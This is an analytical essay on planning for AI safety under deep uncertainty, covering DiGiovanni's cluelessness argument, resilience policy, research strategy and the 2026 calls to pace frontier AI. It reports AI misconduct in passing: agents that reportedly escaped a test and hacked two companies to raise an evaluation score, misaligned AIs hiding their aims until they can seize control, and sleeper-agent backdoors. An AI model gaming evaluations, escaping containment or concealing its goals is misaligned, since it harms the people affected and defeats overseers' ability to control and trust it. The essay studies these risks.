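Much work on AI resembles the bednets more than the road crossing. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. Such a campaign could prevent atrocities against AIs and encourage AIs to cooperate with humans, but it could also make it easier for misaligned AIs to win people's sympathy and take over.

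### DiGiovanni's argument for suspending judgement

DiGiovanni challenges impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, however distant they are in space or time. He set out the argument most clearly in a 2026 summary with the same title as Greaves's, *Cluelessness*. He argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to think an ideally informed version of themselves would expect the first to have better consequences overall. But in his view, people understand the consequences too coarsely to know what that version would expect. He concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

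The argument depends on how to treat probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. DiGiovanni thinks any single number would be arbitrary, so he uses a range, and calls one action better than another only if it is better at every value in that range. Suppose the donor can say only that diplomacy would give the missing condition a probability between 0.75 and 0.95. The probability of success is then between 29 and 37 percent, compared with 31.3 percent without diplomacy, so the donor can't say whether diplomacy would help. If the donor could narrow the range to between 0.85 and 0.92, the probability of success would be between 33 and 36 percent, and diplomacy would be better.

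DiGiovanni applies this method to research on AI control, and the table gives one of his comparisons. The values are on an arbitrary scale, and the table lists changes in probability caused by the research.

| What happens in the long run | Value | Change in probability, hopeful case | Change in probability, gloomy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control | 0.1 | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |
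| Benevolent humans stay in control | 0.6 | +0.2 points | +0.04 points |
| Anything else | −0.2 | 0 | +0.16 points |
| **Total effect on value** | | **+0.0010** | **−0.0003** |

The research makes an AI takeover less likely by the same amount in both cases. It still does harm in the gloomy case, because most of the futures it saves from takeover go wrong in some other way, perhaps through a war with new weapons of mass destruction. DiGiovanni made up both sets of numbers to argue that people have no good reason to prefer one set to the other.

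He distinguishes doubt about whether the intended outcome is better from doubt about whether the action achieves it without doing other damage. A success model with a limited aim, such as avoiding an AI takeover this century, removes the first doubt for anyone who accepts that aim, but the doubt about side effects remains.

People's biases also affect which possibilities they think of. A bias towards action may lead them to think of ways their project could help, and excessive caution may draw their attention to ways it could fail. Most people who write success models want to do something about AI, so they may well be worse at noticing the harm their favourite route could do.

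### Replies to DiGiovanni

MacAskill defends the view that unforeseen effects cancel out, at least when no one has any reason to expect them to go one way rather than another. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consequence should change people's beliefs about the ones they haven't discovered, so the effects won't cancel exactly. A commenter on the summary sees this as good news, because people could correct their estimates in whichever direction the discoveries pointed. DiGiovanni replies that the discoveries point in several directions and it's unclear what to conclude from them overall.

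Greaves and MacAskill replied more directly in a 2021 paper. They accepted that probabilities might be imprecise, but thought no reasonable range would be wide enough to matter here. For example, they considered it unreasonable to believe that work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

Other critics think the argument proves too much. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with eating a sandwich, but it's still reasonable to eat one. DiGiovanni accepts that people are also unaware of some possibilities in everyday decisions. He thinks the difference is that the choice between sensible ways of filling in the missing details doesn't affect the decision to eat the sandwich, but does affect the verdict on work aimed at improving the whole future. One critic objected that we can't compare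 what we are unaware of in the two cases, because we are unaware of it. This seems too strong, since people have eaten a great many sandwiches and hidden dangers would have shown up by now.

In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* invited attacks on the argument. It drew 76 competing essays, according to *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred 2026). The judges awarded several prizes but not the largest, worth up to $50,000, and said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were hardly neutral. DiGiovanni himself was one, and he credits another, Jesse Clifton, with some of the argument's key points. The third, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, had already argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they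 can with limited resources, conflict with reasonable assumptions about how to choose under uncertainty.

One winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that people can rule out some actions even if they accept imprecise probabilities. Suppose a donor has two equally defensible ways of estimating the unlisted conditions. Funding diplomacy scores 10 on the first estimate and 0 on the second, funding a chip registry scores 0 and 10, and funding a report scores 4 on both. Neither diplomacy nor the registry beats the report on both estimates. But choosing between diplomacy and the registry by coin toss gives an expected score of 5 on both, so the donor has a reason not to fund the report. A judge found this neat but not very useful in practice, because an action that isn't ruled out may still look terrible on some estimates. For instance,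 continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company could be the best choice on one estimate and a disaster on another.

Another winner, Magnus Vinding, objected to the rule that an action must come out ahead on every estimate. If diplomacy looks good on 99 estimates and slightly harmful on one, the rule can't be used to decide whether to pursue it. Vinding would prefer to say that the case for diplomacy is strong but not conclusive. One judge worried that people can't say which estimates belong in the range, and so can't measure how strong the case is. That is a fair criticism of any exact formula, but people can often tell a strong case from a weak one without a formula.

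DiGiovanni's argument is hard to refute for someone who wants to improve the whole future of the universe. Most of the success models discussed so far have a more limited aim, at least in their early steps, so the question for them is whether a side effect is likely to be as large as the intended benefit. The answer varies by action. Secretly building up a lead could easily damage conditions that nobody has listed, since it gives rivals a reason to respond in unexpected ways. It's harder to see how better cybersecurity at AI developers would do comparable damage. Nobody can prove that it wouldn't, so people should be less confident in the benefits than their models imply, but they needn't treat the two actions alike.

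### A transition without precedents

A commenter on Katzke and Bullock's article argued that theories of victory come from studying what failed in earlier wars, and that AI offers nothing comparable to study. Wars are common, and the losers usually survive to learn from their mistakes. Nobody has been through a transition to superintelligence, and people might not survive a failed one.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to trust people's intuitive judgements in everyday decisions: people understand deeply how the outcome comes about, and they have often succeeded in similar cases. He thinks people who try to improve the whole future have neither that understanding nor that record of success. The lack of understanding makes the lack of precedent more serious, because a good theory can sometimes replace experience, as it did when engineers who already understood gravity first landed people on the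 Moon.

The discussion of Katzke and Bullock's article also shows how the objection can go too far. Neither side had a precedent for the whole transition, but both had historical evidence about one condition, whether a leader can keep its secrets. The same commenter argued that the United States couldn't have kept its nuclear monopoly because of Soviet spies at Los Alamos, and that much of China's recent technology began with industrial espionage. The authors replied that the Soviet Union still took several years to build a bomb, and that a country with the first advanced AI might use it to protect its networks.

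Breaking a good outcome into conditions lets people look for a separate precedent for each one:

| Condition | Partial precedent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rival countries agree to limits | Failed attempts to prevent the nuclear arms race | Losing control of AI would endanger the country that built it |
| A leader keeps its secrets | Espionage at Los Alamos | A thief can copy and run a finished AI model |
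| Training gives an AI the intended aims | Evolution, which produced people who use birth control | Developers can examine an AI and change how they train it |
| People correct mistakes in time | Earlier technologies that improved living standards | A superintelligence might prevent people from correcting it |

These precedents support different conclusions, and people can choose the ones that suit them. Pessimists often cite what happened to less intelligent species that met humans, while optimists cite the long record of progress. Neither comparison settles much on its own. Stating which condition a precedent is about lets readers ask whether the differences between the precedent and advanced AI matter for that condition.

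Present AI systems are another source of evidence. Researchers can measure how much computing power a training run needs, or test whether one AI reports another's misbehaviour. Such evidence is useful for conditions that already apply to present systems, but much less so for predicting how an AI will behave once it could succeed in taking power, since a misaligned AI might hide its aims until then.

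Forecasting experience may also carry over to AI. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and one critic of DiGiovanni argued that their guesses about which actions will help should therefore be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replied that the unknown factors in AI may be of an entirely different kind. He suggests comparing how well forecasting methods work in fields where people have rarely overturned their conclusions and in fields where they have often done so. A method that works well in both would deserve more trust for AI.

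The lack of precedent is a serious problem for the parts of a model that concern AIs much more capable than people. It is a smaller problem for conditions about governments, companies and chips, where history offers some guidance. It isn't a good reason to avoid models altogether, because if people may not survive a first mistake, they have to do more of their learning beforehand.

### False confidence

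A detailed model can also do harm because people believe it. The simulation heuristic makes a vivid path seem more likely than it is, and a list of guessed probabilities can look like a set of measurements. The danger is greatest when a model seems to show that only one path leads to survival, because almost any sacrifice then looks justified. Russell's argument for preventive war is an extreme example.

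Suppose a drastic act, such as sabotaging a rival country's data centres, raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if the model it is based on is right, but lowers it by 30 points if the model is wrong. The act is worthwhile only if the model is more than 60 percent likely to be right, since 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30. A milder act that raises the chance by 5 points if the model is right and lowers it by 2 points if the model is wrong is worthwhile above about 29 percent. Someone who thinks the model is 50 percent likely to be right should therefore choose the milder act, but would choose the drastic one if they forgot that the model might be wrong.

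Knowing how little one knows can be a useful restraint. Greaves describes people who give much less to charity than they otherwise would because they can't tell whether their donations do good in the long run. A precise estimate might remove their discomfort even if they remained just as ignorant.

However, people who refuse to write down a model still rely on one. DiGiovanni makes this point even though he rejects precise estimates. Anyone who follows a rule of thumb because of its consequences needs some reason to believe those consequences will be good. "Beat China to AGI" is a very vague model, but it could justify acts as drastic as any in a detailed plan, and it's harder to criticise because it leaves out what should happen afterwards. Einstein could answer the case for preventive war by describing the ground invasion it would require, but a call to stand firm would have been harder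 for him to answer.

One advantage of vague models is that people who can't say what a drastic act would achieve may find it harder to persuade others to carry it out. But they will also find it harder to notice that their model has failed. MIRI could see which step of its model had failed because it had written the steps down.

Some of DiGiovanni's critics argue that people make better decisions when they commit to precise probabilities. He replies that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because judging which decisions were better already requires some way of weighing the possible outcomes. Without settling that argument, authors can make their guesses less likely to be mistaken for measurements by giving a wide range of low and high values, as Carlsmith does.

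The risk of false confidence is a good reason to state the probability that a whole model is wrong, and to distrust any action that would be disastrous if it were, but not a good reason to leave the model unstated. Both sides mostly argue from examples like these, so it's hard to say how often explicit models have led people to do something they would otherwise have avoided.

### Which actions the objection counts against

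Confusion about alignment is a reason not to release a powerful AI just because somebody has certified it as aligned. The lack of precedent is a reason against policies that depend on a long series of predictions about superintelligence, and the danger of false confidence is a reason against drastic acts that are worthwhile only if one's model of the conditions is right. People with a rough model can still do plenty, including locating AI chips and protecting a developer's servers, neither of which requires a definition of alignment.

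If DiGiovanni is right, unawareness counts against much more than detailed plans. Impartial altruists would have no reason to prefer a detailed plan, a vague plan or doing nothing to the other two. Even looking longer for better options might not be justified on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni points out that people might find an option that is clearly better than doing nothing, but not clearly better than what they would have done without the extra thought.

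A government that keeps its present policy because the future is so uncertain is assuming that the policy's unforeseen effects are less bad than those of the alternatives. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can make that kind of comparison, so this argument does not support the government's choice.

DiGiovanni thinks commitments such as honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about the total consequences of their actions. Someone might also work to prevent an AI catastrophe for the sake of people alive now. Far fewer unforeseen effects matter to that person than to an impartial altruist. But someone with this aim still has to believe that the work makes a catastrophe less likely, and an unlisted condition could make that belief false.

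## Acting before the model is complete

People who take these doubts seriously still have to decide what to do this year, and most people who work on AI safety do so without a full success model. Some try to prevent a particular failure scenario, some run experiments and build on what works, and some prepare society to cope with whatever happens. These approaches require stating fewer conditions than a success model does, but each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

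A little modelling can still be worthwhile. In the example of the donor choosing between alignment, coordination and a safe leader, it would be worth devoting up to about 11 percent of the donor's effort to finding out how the conditions combine. The main calls to slow AI development in 2026 show why a stated goal matters, because they include much more detail about how to gain time than about what people must achieve with it.

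### Breaking a story of failure

A 2020 essay on AGI safety describes a bomb about to explode near some people. Someone who reasons backward from "nobody gets hurt" might decide to defuse the bomb, realise they don't know how, and conclude that they should take a class in bomb disposal, which there isn't time for. The essay suggests asking why the explosion would hurt anyone. The bomb will throw out bits of metal, people are standing close by, and nothing is in the way. This makes it obvious that moving the people or putting up a barrier would help, and neither requires any knowledge of bombs.

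A complete story of this kind is like a minimal cut set in a fault tree, so preventing any one step keeps everyone safe.

The essay applies this method to an argument by Richard Ngo, which has four steps: people build AIs much more intelligent than humans, the AIs are autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals conflict with ours, and the AIs end up in control. The first and last steps seem hard to prevent because companies have strong economic reasons to build such systems and deploy them widely. The essay therefore concentrates on the two middle steps and arrives at six research questions, including how to stop an AI's goals from becoming large in scope and whether any simple goal would produce an aligned agent.

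This works well if there are only a few ways to fail. If a single story accounts for all of a 65 percent chance of catastrophe, breaking it removes the whole risk. But if the 65 percent comes from ten independent stories with a 10 percent chance each, breaking one only reduces the total to 61 percent. The essay compares this to checking the first ten lines of a thousand-line program for bugs. Unawareness makes the problem worse, since nobody can break a story they haven't thought of.

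The story may also be wrong. Someone who fears that an AI will rewrite its own code to remove its constraints might spend years trying to prevent that, but that work would not help if the danger comes from the goals the AI learned in training.

The essay's author and a reader disagreed about how to divide effort between breaking stories of failure and building stories of success. The author thought that someone who is 80 percent sure that disaster is the default should work only on building a story of success, because that is what such a world needs. The reader pointed out that each further hour on either approach probably achieves less than the one before. If the value of the work grows with the logarithm of the time spent, the best share *x* for stories of success satisfies 0.8/*x* = 0.2/(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.8. Nobody has measured how quickly the returns diminish, so the exact split is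 unreliable, but the reader's case for doing some of both seems right.

### Building forward from experiments

Other researchers start from what they can test today. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, describes two ways of choosing projects. Perez sometimes works from the top down, picking a problem and then looking for an approach. The other way is to work from the bottom up, where Perez tries a technique that seems promising and works out during or after the experiments which problem it might help to solve. The first experiments often take a day or less. Perez then writes up the results and the motivation, and asks others whether the work is worth continuing.

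One example is research on situational awareness, which includes whether a model knows that it is being trained or tested. It's hard to judge whether this is a good research topic in the abstract, because so much depends on the details. Perez simply asked models some questions to see whether they responded in an interesting way, and then had something concrete to discuss.

A one-day experiment needs little justification. If an idea has a 5 percent chance of being worth 100 days of work, testing it for a day has an expected value of five days of work. A project that takes three years to give its first result needs a much stronger argument.

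Perez admits the method has limits. Junior researchers need a mentor who can tell them whether a direction is worthwhile. Experiments also help less when researchers don't yet know what they want to demonstrate. Before the "sleeper agents" study, which found that safety training sometimes fails to remove a model's hidden behaviour, a colleague spent a week thinking about which kind of failure would be worth producing. Some problems also have deadlines, which is a reason to begin with the problem. Perez thought, for example, that developers had to stop people from tricking models into misbehaving before scaling the models up much further.

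One critic called this a recipe for mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. The reply was that this depends on whether alignment research is short of good ideas or short of people to carry them out. Doing more work quickly is valuable if existing research agendas are promising, but otherwise fast experiments will produce many results that don't matter. So experiment-led research doesn't need a model of success, but it relies on the topics people already talk about being roughly the right ones.

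Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends a similar approach for a whole company. It describes research plans as short-term bets, on the principle that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". It divides possible futures into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a substantial scientific effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can solve alignment, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

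Anthropic's portfolio includes research on making AI safer and research on measuring how safe it is. If alignment proves impossible, the failure of the research on making AI safer would be a warning, and the research on measuring safety would help convince other people of the danger. This is a small success model with one strategic parameter, the difficulty of alignment. In the pessimistic scenario, success also depends on the world's institutions acting on the evidence.

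Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world, where alignment is nearly impossible, might look like an optimistic one, where it is easy, until very powerful AI exists. It concludes that people should assume they may be in the pessimistic world until they have enough evidence that they aren't. One reader objected that the company's actions don't fit this, because training more powerful models quickly is fairly harmless in the optimistic world but very dangerous in the pessimistic one. Parts of a portfolio can therefore work against each other, as when some of the money funds a race and some funds a moratorium.

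Anthropic has since become more cautious about speed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June the company wanted a coordinated international agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", partly because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. The three scenarios of 2023 differ in how hard alignment is but not in how fast AI improves, so the company couldn't have used them to decide when to change course because of rapid progress.

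### Resilience when experts disagree

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect experts to agree on which future to prepare for. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. But they want governments to choose policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if this prediction is wrong.

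They think compromise between the two camps is unlikely to work, because a defence against one danger can increase another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, for example, but it also concentrates power. They don't think governments can settle the matter with probabilities either. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules, but there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model for AI risk.

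Their answer is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | If superintelligence is the real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of society | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helps |
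| Prepare defences and warnings | Early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spread AI and its regulation widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators | May make the AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the last group cautiously while staying ready to change course. But some policies in the group can't be reversed. A developer can't take back an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, for example, so anyone who supports open models has to be fairly confident that they won't be dangerous. That is the kind of judgement about the future that resilience was supposed to make unnecessary.

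Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), relies heavily on the history of cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, people kept their access to computers. Software companies improved their testing and issued fixes faster, and some paid outsiders to report flaws. A similar approach could work against biological weapons, since better screening of synthetic biology orders would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI.

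Like Popper's piecemeal reform, this approach assumes that people survive the first shocks and learn from them. That assumption is reasonable for most cyberattacks, but much less so for an AI that could take control permanently.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access would gain only a few months, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Plan A and MIRI's proposed halt both treat chips as such a bottleneck. The two sides are partly talking about different models, since rivals may copy an existing model within months and still need an enormous number of chips to train and run a far more capable one. Whether they would need that many chips is an empirical question, and it probably divides the two sides more than the value of resilience does.

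Resilience also takes a lot of cooperation. A president can restrict a company by executive order, but stronger defences for hospitals, schools and power grids require legislation, money and many agencies working together. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason the American government has done so little to build resilience.

LawAI, a legal research group, states the assumptions behind its related strategy, radical optionality. They include a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, deep uncertainty about what it will be able to do, and the inevitability of some government oversight. A list like this takes little time to write and lets readers see what would have to be false for the strategy to be a mistake.

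### How rarely people have acted early without feedback

Experiments and resilience both depend on feedback, meaning signs of whether an effort is working while there is still time to change it. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for historical cases to find out whether people can prepare for a danger without feedback.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes a case of early action that would closely match AI safety. In such a case, the danger is new, few leading scientists worry about it, and the response relies on a complicated prediction. The response is useful for little else, gets hardly any feedback, and begins at least fifteen years before the expected event.

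The best match was the physicist Leó Szilárd. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. However, Szilárd is a poor example of prevention, because countries still built nuclear weapons. In 1939 he and Einstein even wrote to Roosevelt suggesting that the United States pursue them, because they feared Germany would build them first.

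For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 further leads, including Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, preparations for solar storms, and the Year 2000 computer problem. The researcher scored each lead from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, giving extra weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had. The average score was 5.6. Antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, slightly below Szilárd's 7.24.

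The cases resembled AI safety least on feedback, averaging only 3.8. Even efforts that seemed to be a single attempt had some feedback. People preparing New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could plan their mountain defences by watching which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

AI Impacts offers two interpretations. Feedback may be so common that people working on AI will get some too, or AI may be unusual in offering so little. Each is probably true of some parts of the problem. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident provided useful feedback about containing current systems, but not about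 an AI that would need only one attempt to take over.

The survey doesn't give a success rate, because the researcher scored how closely each case resembled AI safety, not whether the effort worked. The scores are also rough, since more than half of the cases could have outscored Szilárd on the researcher's high estimates. Still, the researcher found no clear example of people solving a severe and complex problem decades ahead with almost no feedback. This counts against any plan that can't be corrected along the way, including a detailed success model that nobody revises.

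### How much effort to spend on finding out

Analysis can sometimes replace feedback by answering a question before anyone commits money. Rozendal and colleagues thought in 2019 that the next dollar should go to this kind of strategy research. In the donor's case, it's possible to say more precisely how much money it deserves.

The donor can raise the probability of one condition by 0.1, but doesn't know how the conditions combine. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that success needs alignment plus either coordination or a safe leader, and a 40 percent chance that it needs all three. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the chance of success.

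| What the donor backs | Gain if success needs all three | Gain if it needs alignment plus either | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 5.8 = 3.96 |
| Coordination | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 4.2 = 3.24 |
| Safe leader | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 3.6 = 3.12 |

Without further information, the donor should back alignment. If the donor first learns which structure is right, they can back the safe leader when success needs all three conditions and alignment otherwise. The expected gain is then 0.4 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 5.8 = 4.44 points, which is 0.48 points more than without the information.

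Analysis uses effort that the donor could have spent on the conditions. If gains are proportional to effort and the donor spends a share *s* on analysis, the expected gain is (1 − *s*) × 4.44. This is more than 3.96 only if *s* is below 0.108, so the analysis is worth at most about 11 percent of the donor's effort. That limit changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Largest share worth spending on analysis |
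|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| A 90 percent chance of alignment plus either | 2% |
| A 35 percent chance of alignment plus either | 21% |
| The analysis gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time | 3% |
| Gains grow with the square root of effort | 20% |
| Backing alignment would do 2.4 points of harm if success needs all three | 27% |

Analysis is most valuable when the donor is undecided between the options, when the wrong choice would do harm, and when the last tenth of the effort would have achieved little. Errors reduce its value quickly. If the analyst is right less than about 73 percent of the time, the donor should ignore the advice and back alignment.

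The limit rises with the number of donors who would use the answer. Ten donors with equal budgets facing the same choice could together justify spending slightly more than one donor's entire budget on finding the answer, if they shared the result. This is a fairly good argument for a few people to publish success models while most people do something else.

### Which work should come early

The donor's calculation doesn't account for time, but analysis is worthless if it arrives too late. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains why some kinds of work are worth more early and others late.

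The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

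Other work is worth more the sooner people do it. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course early prevents more wasted effort. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people develop them early. Early recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Research with many sequential stages should also start early, though he was less certain how much that mattered.

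Writing a success model is mostly a way of setting course, so on this view it should come early. Ord allowed for some early direct research if it helped to set the course or attract people. One commenter went further and argued that people should experiment as well as theorise from the start, because trying things teaches lessons that theorising cannot.

Ord recommended about a decade of setting course, building skills and growing the field, followed by more direct research on specific risks. He based this on surveys in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. That decade ended in 2024, so even on those old forecasts it would now be time to shift towards direct research.

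Forecasts have moved earlier since then, but people still disagree. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord contrasts Amodei with the researcher Ege Erdil. In early 2025, Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord thinks most people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than choose a side.

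Ord's median forecast for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at almost every intellectual task is 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it arrives within about a year and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25. The forecasts are only roughly comparable because they define the AI slightly differently.

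Their disagreement matters most for slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one in five chance AI will have transformed the world by then, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the book would more likely than not come too late. But even on his forecast, a success model that takes one year to write has only about a one in ten chance of coming too late. So people who disagree about dates can agree that there is time for a year of modelling, as long as others can act on the result quickly. If acting on the model means introducing a policy that takes four more years, the whole project takes five years, as long as the book.

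Ord also warns that plans tied to present conditions will become outdated if advanced AI takes longer to arrive. By 2035, different companies might lead the field, and American export controls might have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. A success model for later dates should therefore rely less on who is ahead today. One advantage of working directly on AI safety now is that fewer people are doing it than probably will be later.

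### Slowing down without an agreed end state

If a year of work could matter this much, an extra year is clearly desirable. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Axios reports that he also paused some of OpenAI's own training. His argument resembles the resilience argument, but adds a delay so that defences can catch up.

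A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

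The letter does say the time would be used to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", but it sets no finishing point for these activities. A government could do all three for five years and be unable to tell from the letter whether it had done enough.

Soares went through these purposes one at a time. He thought "emerging risks" could mean either that present models sometimes escape from tests or that future ones might replace humanity, and that the two risks need very different amounts of time. He doubted that security measures would contain a rapidly self-improving superintelligence, and asked how oversight would solve the problem. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

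Both seem right about different stages. People with very different goals can build a brake together, and it would be a mistake to delay that work until they agree on where to stop. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, because he thought having no plan for one would be negligent. Once someone uses the brake, though, the ambiguity becomes a problem, because competitors will want to release it as soon as possible and nobody will have agreed on what has to happen first.

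Amodei's proposals are more specific about methods. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists its five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, reports that the legal speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

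Testing and outside evaluators could produce evidence about whether a model is safe. But a fixed waiting period ends on schedule whatever that evidence shows, unless the law also requires developers to pass a test. Amodei said in September that he wanted risk prevention to keep up with capabilities, and a fixed wait achieves this only if the prevention work happens to be finished in that time.

Suppose researchers need another 12 months to develop a reliable test for hidden aims, and developers are 10 months away from a model that must have the test. A single 75-day wait gives the researchers just enough time, but a 14-day wait doesn't. If they need 18 months, a 75-day wait leaves them more than five months short. Repeating the wait for several models would add more time, but nobody can tell how many waits are enough without specifying what the researchers have to finish.

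Other calls do set conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state AI laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) asking AI companies to work together on pacing, and tied this to progress on alignment and safety. People could cite the lack of a broad consensus as a reason not to proceed, though they could argue for years about what counts as one.

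A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signed the July letter came closest to stating a condition that researchers could work towards. The researcher wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters", and that they need the option of slowing down until they can.
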